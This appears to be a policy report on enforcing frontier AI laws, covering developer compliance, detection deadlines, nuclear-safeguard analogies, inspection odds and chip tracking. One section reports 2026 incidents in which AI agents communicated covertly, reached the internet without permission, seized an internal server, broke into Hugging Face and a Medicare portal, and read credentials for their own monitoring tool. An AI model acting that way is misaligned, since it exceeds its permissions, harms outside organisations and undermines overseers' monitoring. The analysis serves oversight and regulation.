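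A developer that wants to avoid a repeat can make less demanding promises or put them in a different document. OpenAI said it would state its intended meaning more clearly in later versions of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Code of Practice. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI may have separated the documents only for administrative reasons. Keeping the stricter promises apart from the legally required ones could still leave the state with less to enforce, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements might apply to both documents.

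### Voluntary promises and the first year of SB 53

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as outside testing, security and research into risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the commitments and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

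A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may guard its weights well without describing how, so the scores can't distinguish broken promises from unreported compliance. That is a weakness, but a regulator without access to the companies would have the same difficulty.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by a few more, promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris the following February. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks they found, from about twenty signatories, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical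 limit on acceptable risk, and most did not specify a level of capability at which the company would pause development. The study did not assess whether companies followed their frameworks, so a company with a low score could still have done everything it promised.

Some signatories broke the Seoul promises or came close. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months, but did not do so until August. This was an open breach, though the promise had no legal force. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its commitments. Google said that it had honoured them and had described the first release as experimental. Like OpenAI's later argument, this dispute was about when a duty begins.

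SB 53 turned promises of this kind into law, and its first year should show whether that made a difference. In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues give the fullest account of what the law is meant to achieve. They describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify it. They consider the law a critical first step, but say that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research and cause an intelligence explosion.

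Their report is meant to guide the state in implementing the law, not to audit who obeyed it. Its contributors include people who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, which brings expertise but also some interest in the arrangement succeeding. Verification is the weaker half of the bargain. A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was arguing for stronger rules, but its prediction fits the Codex case well, in which a watchdog read a public document, a journalist reported the complaint, and the state declined to comment.

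### Gas turbines and pirated books

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show much about what developers do when obeying them is burdensome. But older laws have already limited how developers could get two things they badly wanted, electricity and training data.

xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, in 122 days by its own account, which was faster than the local grid could supply it. The company brought in gas turbines and ran them without an air permit. The county health department accepted that turbines standing in one place for less than 364 days did not need one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, argued that the federal Clean Air Act contains no such exemption for machines of this size. In the spring of 2025, when the city's mayor said that only 15 of the turbines were running, the Center flew a thermal camera over the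 site and recorded heat from 33.

In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, about a year after the first had started up. In January 2026, according to the Guardian, the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that portable or temporary use exempts such turbines from permits. By then xAI had brought turbines to Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, to power a second data centre. Regulators there had also treated them as temporary.

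The Center called this a plain breach of federal law. Since the local regulator agreed with xAI, it is safer to describe the company's use of the Memphis turbines as self-serving interpretation of the law, at least for the period before the federal agency stated its position. Either way, xAI trained its models while others argued about the permit. The episode is mildly encouraging about detection, because a private group with an aircraft found out what the turbines were doing, although the turbines were not shut off as a result.

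The evidence on books is stronger because a judge examined it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025 he ruled that fair use covered training a model on books and scanning books the company had bought, but not building a permanent library from pirated copies. He also recorded that Anthropic had not bought the books at the start because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

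Anthropic settled the case before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A settlement is not a finding of liability, but this case is the closest in the record to an established breach of a clear law by a frontier developer, and Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful. The company could afford to comply, since it later spent millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books. Not doing so at the start mainly saved it time.

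American copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, or about $72 billion for the same 480,000 books. Unlike the state AI laws, it makes clear that each book counts as a separate violation, and that made the threat serious enough to produce a settlement hundreds of times larger than any single penalty in those laws. But the payment came late. The authors sued in August 2024, about three years after the first downloads, and by the time they were paid, Anthropic had since become one of the leading developers. The month it agreed to pay, it announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. It is doubtful that the payment will deter the next company, since an executive could reasonably conclude that the infringement was worth it.

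In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Meta's training on thirteen authors' books was fair use, largely because the authors had not offered enough evidence that it harmed the market for their work. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated copies while downloading them.

That lawsuit also contains some of the clearest allegations of concealment. Citing internal messages, the plaintiffs claim that Meta staff avoided the company's servers so that nobody could trace the downloads. In a separate case, authors suing OpenAI have asked why it deleted two datasets of pirated books in 2022. OpenAI has said it was no longer using them. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. No court has found that either company hid evidence of a violation.

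In its 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its training data. Its paper on the next version, published just after authors had begun to sue, described the data only as coming from publicly available sources. Companies had commercial reasons to say less, and silence about training data was usually legal. Still, if a rule relies on voluntary disclosure, evidence of violations can disappear as soon as disclosure would hurt the company.

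The lack of proven concealment by AI developers is only weak reassurance. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests for about six years before American regulators exposed it in 2015, even though the car industry had mandatory testing and experienced inspectors. SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, so a frontier developer that had hidden a violation since then would have done so for far less time than Volkswagen did.

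### When developers have held back

However, developers have sometimes slowed their own research after security incidents. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and a hold, still in place on 18 August, on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly and introduced monitoring that used about a fifth as much computation as the monitored models. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, said in August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

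These pauses are the best evidence that a leading developer will accept a delay when no regulator has ordered one, though OpenAI's were not entirely voluntary. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halt further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it decided that Astra might be at that level. It paused many tasks involving the model but let those that met its new security requirements continue. If a model that might be Critical had to be treated as Critical, as OpenAI had treated uncertainty about the High rating in February, the framework required a halt first and new requirements afterwards. OpenAI could answer that it had now specified the safeguards, at least for the work it permitted. The company was again interpreting its own rule when it had a valuable model at stake, although this time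 its decision delayed some of its work.

Both companies also had selfish reasons to stop. Their models had attacked outsiders, customers and prosecutors were watching, and another incident could have hurt them more than losing two weeks of training. Because both slowed down around the same time, neither gave the other much of an advantage.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. The White House and Seoul scores are a reason to wait and see whether the companies keep these promises. The two men also mainly endorsed a slowdown that rivals would join, which is much easier to offer than slowing down alone.

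AI companies have come to support some state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI lobbied against it in 2025, but in August 2026 asked California to strengthen it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law, which requires annual audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). An expert quoted by Fortune suggested that stronger rules might help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. That may be right, but OpenAI's support would still be useful even if its motive were selfish, because a company that benefits from a rule has a reason to want its rivals held to it.

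The more serious limitation is that these laws require little. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the Attorney General sue over serious harm. Companies can also avoid a burdensome rule by not releasing models where it applies. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that frontier developers have sometimes released models late in those markets, or not at all. Delaying or withholding a release because of regulation is legal and protects European customers from the product, but it does not restrict the developer's internal use of a model in California.

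### A rule that would cost a developer its lead

Anthropic's policy comes closest to a test of whether a developer would give up its competitive position for safety. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what anyone else did. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

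This broke no promise, because Anthropic changed the policy openly and before the original condition had forced it to stop. The reasoning is also respectable, since a careful developer that drops out may leave the field to careless ones. But the new policy follows the same pattern as the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader chooses more safety only when it has a larger lead. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two of the developers that write most about catastrophic risk have thus stated in advance that their restraint depends partly on what their competitors do.

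No frontier developer has yet faced a binding rule that would let a rival overtake it if it complied, so predicting how one would respond means extrapolating from much smaller sacrifices. To comply with the rules they faced, OpenAI would have had to restrict its own use of a coding model until it had built better safeguards, xAI to wait months for a permit, and Anthropic to buy books. All three put speed first. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did accept delays of several weeks, but only after their own models had caused a scandal. A company would find it far harder than any of these to accept a year-long legal halt that applied to it alone and was based on a danger its executives did not believe in.

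A large developer is more likely to argue that a rule does not apply, lobby to change it, and design around its threshold than to violate it in secret. The chipmaker Nvidia designed around a threshold when the United States restricted exports of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia obeyed the rule, and within weeks it was offering Chinese customers a version that fell just below the limit. The government took a year to close the gap. A developer facing a cap of 10^26 FLOP would probably look for the best model it could train with slightly less.

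This kind of resistance is more manageable than secret disobedience, because it happens largely in public and courts can still reach the company. But it can use up all the time available to respond. If a developer decides for itself whether a rule applies, and the authorities review that decision only after the model is in use, the developer can gain months with even a weak argument. A rule meant to stop an intelligence explosion would need someone outside the company to make that decision before the training run or internal deployment begins.

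## How quickly a violation must be detected

Unless a regulator rules on a project before it begins, officials have to catch a violation while it is under way. Since deciding and stopping also have to fit inside the response window, the deadline for detection is

detection time < response window − time to decide − time to stop

Suppose a forbidden project becomes irreversible after 29 days, a regulator needs ten days to weigh the evidence and obtain an order, and shutting the project down takes one more. Somebody then has to notice the project within 18 days of its start. Nobody will know these figures exactly in advance, so a cautious regulator would assume that the project will become irreversible quickly and that the response will be slow.

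### The precedent in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with deadlines of this kind for decades. Its inspectors look for diversion, which is when a state takes nuclear material out of peaceful use, perhaps to build a bomb. The 2001 edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough for one weapon, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon, and sets its target detection time to match.

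| Material | Conversion time | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA bases these estimates on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built its secret workshops, tested the process on dummy parts and assembled the rest of the bomb. It also accepts that inspections can fail. When it plans how much material to sample, it aims for a 90% chance of detection where it wants high assurance and 20% where low assurance is enough, and it usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

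The first row of the table looks wrong, as Cochran (2005) argued in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so 7–10 days is a realistic time for making such parts, yet the agency allows itself a month to detect a violation. He also wrote that even a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The IAEA's staff would not have time to write a report for the agency's board, and the board would not have time to go to the UN Security Council. Inspections were also less frequent than the targets required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

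Cochran's criticism of the IAEA applies directly to AI. The IAEA compared detection time with the response window, which left almost no time to decide what to do and stop the violation. An AI regulator that used the same method would make the same mistake.

The IAEA's practice of varying the interval with the danger is more useful. It accepts longer intervals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material, and under the 2022 edition its inspectors plan around the routes each state could take to a weapon. The conversion times did not change between the two editions, but AI regulators can't expect their figures to last twenty years.

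### The length of a training run

The closest thing AI has to a conversion time is the length of a training run:

length of run = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer achieves only part of their maximum speed. That fraction is called utilisation. If each chip's maximum speed is 10^15 FLOP per second, as before, and utilisation is 40%, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 289 days.

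A company that could keep a million chips equally busy would finish in about three days. Regulators therefore have the least time to deal with the developers that have the most chips, so it would make sense to inspect the largest sites most often.

The end of the training run only roughly marks the end of the response window. The developer still has to put the finished model to work on AI research, which adds time. The IAEA's conversion time omits a similar final step, assembling the bomb. But developers also save versions of a model during training, and one saved on day 20 might already be dangerous, which could shorten the window.

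The wording of the law also affects how much of the 29 days an inspector can use. Under a simple cap of 10^26 FLOP, the developer breaks the law only when its total passes the limit. An inspector who arrives on day 15 finds a run of about half the permitted size, which is still legal. If the law instead requires a licence before a large run begins, an unlicensed run is a violation from the first day, and the same inspector could report it.

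Good records could lengthen the window further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Verifiers check the register, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example above, a forbidden run needs about 69 million chip-hours, and a site with 100,000 chips produces 2.4 million a day. If verifiers can account for 90% of those, the remaining 10% would take 289 days to add up to a forbidden run. But Scher and Thiergart expect such checks to be difficult against a state that is trying to cheat, and they think most of the methods they survey need years of research before they can be used.

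### Inspections, reports and audits

Suppose inspectors visit a site every 91 days and always recognise a forbidden run when they see one. If a 29-day run starts at a random point between two visits, the chance that a visit falls within it is 29/91, or about 32%.

Less capable inspectors who come every week would do much better here than perfect ones who come rarely. Suppose they have only a 50% chance of noticing the run on each visit. At least four of their visits fall within the run. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing it four times is 0.5^4, or about 6%, so they catch it about 94% of the time.

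Both results depend on optimistic assumptions. A disguise that works in the first week will probably work in the second, and if it works either every time or never, four visits are no better than one and the chance of detection stays at 50%. A developer planning a violation also wouldn't choose its start date at random. If the quarterly visits were on fixed dates, it would start the morning after one visit and finish two months before the next.

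Unpredictable visits make it much harder for a developer to schedule a run between inspections, and the IAEA already uses short-notice random inspections. If visits came at random times, on average once a quarter, the chance of at least one during a 29-day run would be about 27%. This is a little lower than 32%, but the developer could not reduce it by choosing when to start the run.

Inspectors also have to catch the run early enough for officials to decide and act before it ends. With the 18-day deadline from the earlier example, a perfect quarterly inspection succeeds only about 20% of the time, and the weekly inspections about 82%. To reach the IAEA's 90% standard, the weekly inspectors would have to make four visits in 18 days, or one every four or five days. More visits also produce more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly inspections would raise between two and three a year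 at each site, and each would take time from the people who have to judge the real case.

Quarterly reports do worse than any of these inspections. Even a 29-day run that began on the last day of a quarter would finish a day before New York's 30-day filing deadline. A run that began on the first day would finish about three months before the deadline.

An annual audit has only about an 8% chance of taking place during the run. Auditors also look at past records, so they may well discover a finished run, but typically about six months late. Late discovery could still deter a company that worries about fines, but not one that expects to be beyond punishment by then.

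The table gives the chance that each check would catch a run before it ends, under the same assumptions.

| Check (illustration) | 29-day run on 100,000 chips | 289-day run on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly inspection that always notices | 32% | Certain |
| Quarterly inspection that notices half the time | 16% | At least 88% |
| Weekly inspection that notices half the time | 94% | Almost certain |
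| Quarterly report filed on the last permitted day | Always too late | In time, if the developer reports the run honestly |
| Annual audit that recognises a run in progress | 8% | 79% |

Existing reporting schedules could thus be adequate for a slow run on a modest number of chips, but they are far too slow for a fast run by one of the largest companies.

### Whether automated research will shorten the window

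The response window also depends on how quickly researchers can improve a model. If AI systems did most of the research, a developer might go from a permitted model to a dangerous one much faster than today.

Some of the strongest evidence that this has begun is Anthropic's index of its own AI research, in which the share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figure deserves some caution.

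The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the wider evidence in 2026 and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a simple forecasting model in which AI performs over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

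There is also good evidence that AI progress has not yet taken off. A 2026 paper led by economist Tom Cunningham finds that the feedback loops in which AI improves AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Such a loop sustains itself only if each gain in ability leads to another at least as large. If a gain of 10 points led to another of 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total would approach 20 points and progress from the loop would fade out. The Institute for Progress adds that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models moved onto a higher trend. The institute also warns that a shortage of data could limit progress even after full automation.

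The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose AI did a share *s* of the research instantly, and people took as long as before to do the rest. Research would then go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If *s* were 26%, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, which would be easy to miss in test results, and work that takes people a year would take about nine months. At 90%, research would go ten times as fast, and the same work would take about five weeks. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast, and the work would take less than four days.

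This is a simplification, because Anthropic's index measures who leads the work, not how much time it saves. Experiments also need computation, and faster thinking does not shorten a 29-day run. But AI researchers could find more efficient training methods. If they cut the computation needed by two-thirds, the run would take about ten days and fall well below the 10^26 threshold.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so a law that tightens inspections only after clear evidence of faster progress might not do so until little time is left to detect a violation. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds in advance for automated research likely to pose severe risks, and shifting resources away from that research once a developer crosses them. The same thresholds could trigger more frequent inspections. This seems better than fixing an inspection interval in a statute, provided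 someone other than the developer measures the automation.

### How quickly developers noticed their own incidents in 2026

These calculations use a made-up probability that a violation is noticed. The nearest real evidence comes from incidents in which AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own, got into other organisations' computers. These incidents show how quickly developers notice events in their own systems and how long they then take to tell anyone. They are weak evidence of how long a deliberate violation would stay hidden, because the developers did not intend them.

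| Incident | Began | Developer discovered it | Developer disclosed it | Start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July (attack lasted until 13 July) | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | 9–10 days |
| OpenAI, Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April | – | 30 July | 3–4 months |
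| Google | May | – | Confirmed in September | 3–5 months |

The Hugging Face attack has the shortest delay, largely because the victim found it independently and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 19 July about a different break-in, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote to OpenAI, complaining that it recognised its responsibility only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

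Nine days would fit inside a 29-day window, but OpenAI had received warnings long before. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline and repaired it. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

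The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so detection had worked, at least partly. The failure was in the decision that followed. A regulator that measured only detection time would have considered this a success.

Most of what is known about the early warnings comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the rest, but no outsider has checked it to the same standard.

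Stopping the agents also took longer than the first response suggests. On 19 July, responders began halting the test about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the meantime agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. A developer can hardly rely on monitoring if the agents might be able to use such credentials to switch it off.

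OpenAI has since set much shorter targets. It wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and it expects on-call teams to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. It says its present monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging the system against an attack it has already studied. The targets also cover only OpenAI's internal response, so meeting them would not inform a regulator.

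The Medicare incident took much longer to detect. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that an agent researching medical spending got around the blocks on a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The government's systems also missed the intrusion.

OpenAI discovered the breach about eight weeks later. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* attributes the discovery to a review that OpenAI began partly because of the Hugging Face attack. The company then took nearly four weeks to inform the government. It has said it wanted to finish investigating first, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

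The authorities added a further delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, says OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September, but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Twelve days passed between the notice and the government's first question, close to half the length of the 29-day run.

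Slow discovery and slow disclosure need different remedies. A statutory reporting deadline could have removed most of OpenAI's four-week wait, and a staffed emergency contact could have saved the government several days. But only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed anything. That period alone was about twice as long as the run in the example.

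The cases at Anthropic and Google took months from start to disclosure, though the dates in the table do not show whether the delay was in discovering the incidents or in disclosing them. Anthropic's models had broken into the three organisations during badly configured security tests. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed their incidents in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Some of these cases would probably have stayed unknown for much longer if one victim had not noticed an intruder and written about it.

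The sample also leaves out every incident that nobody has found, so the true average delay is probably longer. A deliberate violation would differ because the leaders of a company that trains a forbidden model know about it from the first day. The delay would depend entirely on how long they could keep anyone else from finding out.

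## Finding projects that nobody has declared

Inspectors can catch a forbidden training run only at a site they know about. A developer intent on breaking the law could secretly buy chips and install them in an undeclared building. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, argues that no equivalent of nuclear inspection could find such a project. Koonin is a physicist and former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, so he knows the nuclear side of the comparison well.

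Like Joy and McGinnis, Koonin starts from a contrast with nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors can visit plants and measure uranium or plutonium, and satellites, seismometers and air samples can reveal what a state fails to declare. AI development, he says, offers nothing similar. A data centre that trains language models differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather. Anyone can buy the chips, researchers publish the methods, and a finished model is a file that a person can copy in seconds and run without any outward sign. Even a biological weapons programme might give itself away by ordering suspicious DNA or vaccinating its own population. Koonin says that a determined AI developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", and he ranks AI as harder to detect than either nuclear or biological weapons.

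He is right about finished models, because someone who steals one can run it in an ordinary data centre, and counting chips would not reveal the theft. He is also largely right about ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise concludes that AI research appears harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few chips.

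Training a frontier model is much harder to hide and far more expensive. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chip assumed in earlier examples, which would cost $139 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Buying the hardware costs far more. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is roughly as fast as the assumed chip, and researchers often express other chips' speed in H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion.

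Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (learned numbers), trained on rented machines. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the data. If we assume 15 trillion fragments, his model would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Those laws therefore would not cover this run, though he may well be right that nobody outside could tell it from a weather forecast.

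His comparison with weather forecasting also concerns what a data centre is doing, which inspectors would investigate at a site they already know about. To find an undeclared project, they first need to know where the specialised chips are. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' power went to work other than AI, so most data centres would not have held many of these chips.

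### How size changes the problem

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give the most useful answer to Koonin in *How to Catch a GPU*, because they ask how small a project has to be before each method fails. They conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. In the table below, the power and cooling figures for the three smaller sites come from their paper. The other figures are illustrative and use the assumed chip at 40% utilisation.

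| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might see | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
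| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 289 days |

Koonin's argument therefore becomes stronger as the legal limit gets lower. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that a site with 1,000 chips could reach in a month. The same site would need eight years to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP. If legislators choose a lower limit because they fear smaller models, it will also be harder to enforce.

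Technical progress will make undeclared projects harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that, each year, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends continued, after one year a site just small enough to escape notice could do nearly five times as much useful training.

### Counting chips from the factory to the buyer

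Very few companies can make the chips, although Koonin says they are commercially available. TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips, only ASML makes the lithography machines they require, and three companies produce the necessary high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an inspectorate would have to watch fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and again at testing, packaging and installation, so a chip that never reached a registered site would appear as a gap in the records. They could find the gap within weeks of a missed delivery, before anyone had used the chip for training.

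Counting new chips misses those already sold. To find those, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. They expect even classified government programmes bought most of their chips through channels that left some record. This seems plausible for chips from Nvidia or AMD, but a government with its own chip industry could divert chips before any foreigner counted them.

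Epoch AI has attempted such a count from public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show which building it is in, and Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips.

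A better count that covered 99% of 10 million comparable chips would still miss 100,000, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. To be sure that fewer than 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of 20.2 million, the counters would have to account for more than 99.95% of them, and no published count comes close to that.

This doesn't mean that a secret project with 100,000 chips exists. Missing chips may be broken or scattered among hundreds of universities and small companies, and somebody would have to gather them before using them for a large run. They need not all be in one building, though. Scher and Thiergart describe a run spread over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. They think a state could easily afford it, even if it cost 30% more than a run in one place.

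The problem also grows with the industry. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the missing 1% would contain 2.5 times as much computing power a year later.

### Registries, location checks and cloud customers

A registry lists who owns each chip and where it should be. The draft treaty would make it illegal to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. A rule like this gives officials much more time to find an undeclared project, because the project breaks the law as soon as it assembles its chips, rather than when training starts or passes a limit.

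Officials can check the registry by visiting sites or by testing a chip's location remotely. In a ping-based check, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take less than ten milliseconds there and back, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away but not closer. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Hong Kong, so a reply within ten milliseconds to a computer in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip had not moved to Hong Kong.

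The method depends on a secret key inside the chip that proves which chip is replying. If someone extracts the key, another device can reply in its place. A chip with no network connection does not reply, which may mean that someone is hiding it or only that it is in storage. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that such checks would be affordable and would generate leads, but have significant shortcomings. It recommends sending inspectors to follow up. A ping could raise suspicion within a day, but confirming or dismissing that suspicion might take weeks.

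The US Congress is close to requiring something similar. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that a forbidden user has obtained them (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but it was not yet law.

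The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had worked with Nvidia on the technical details, but the company put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

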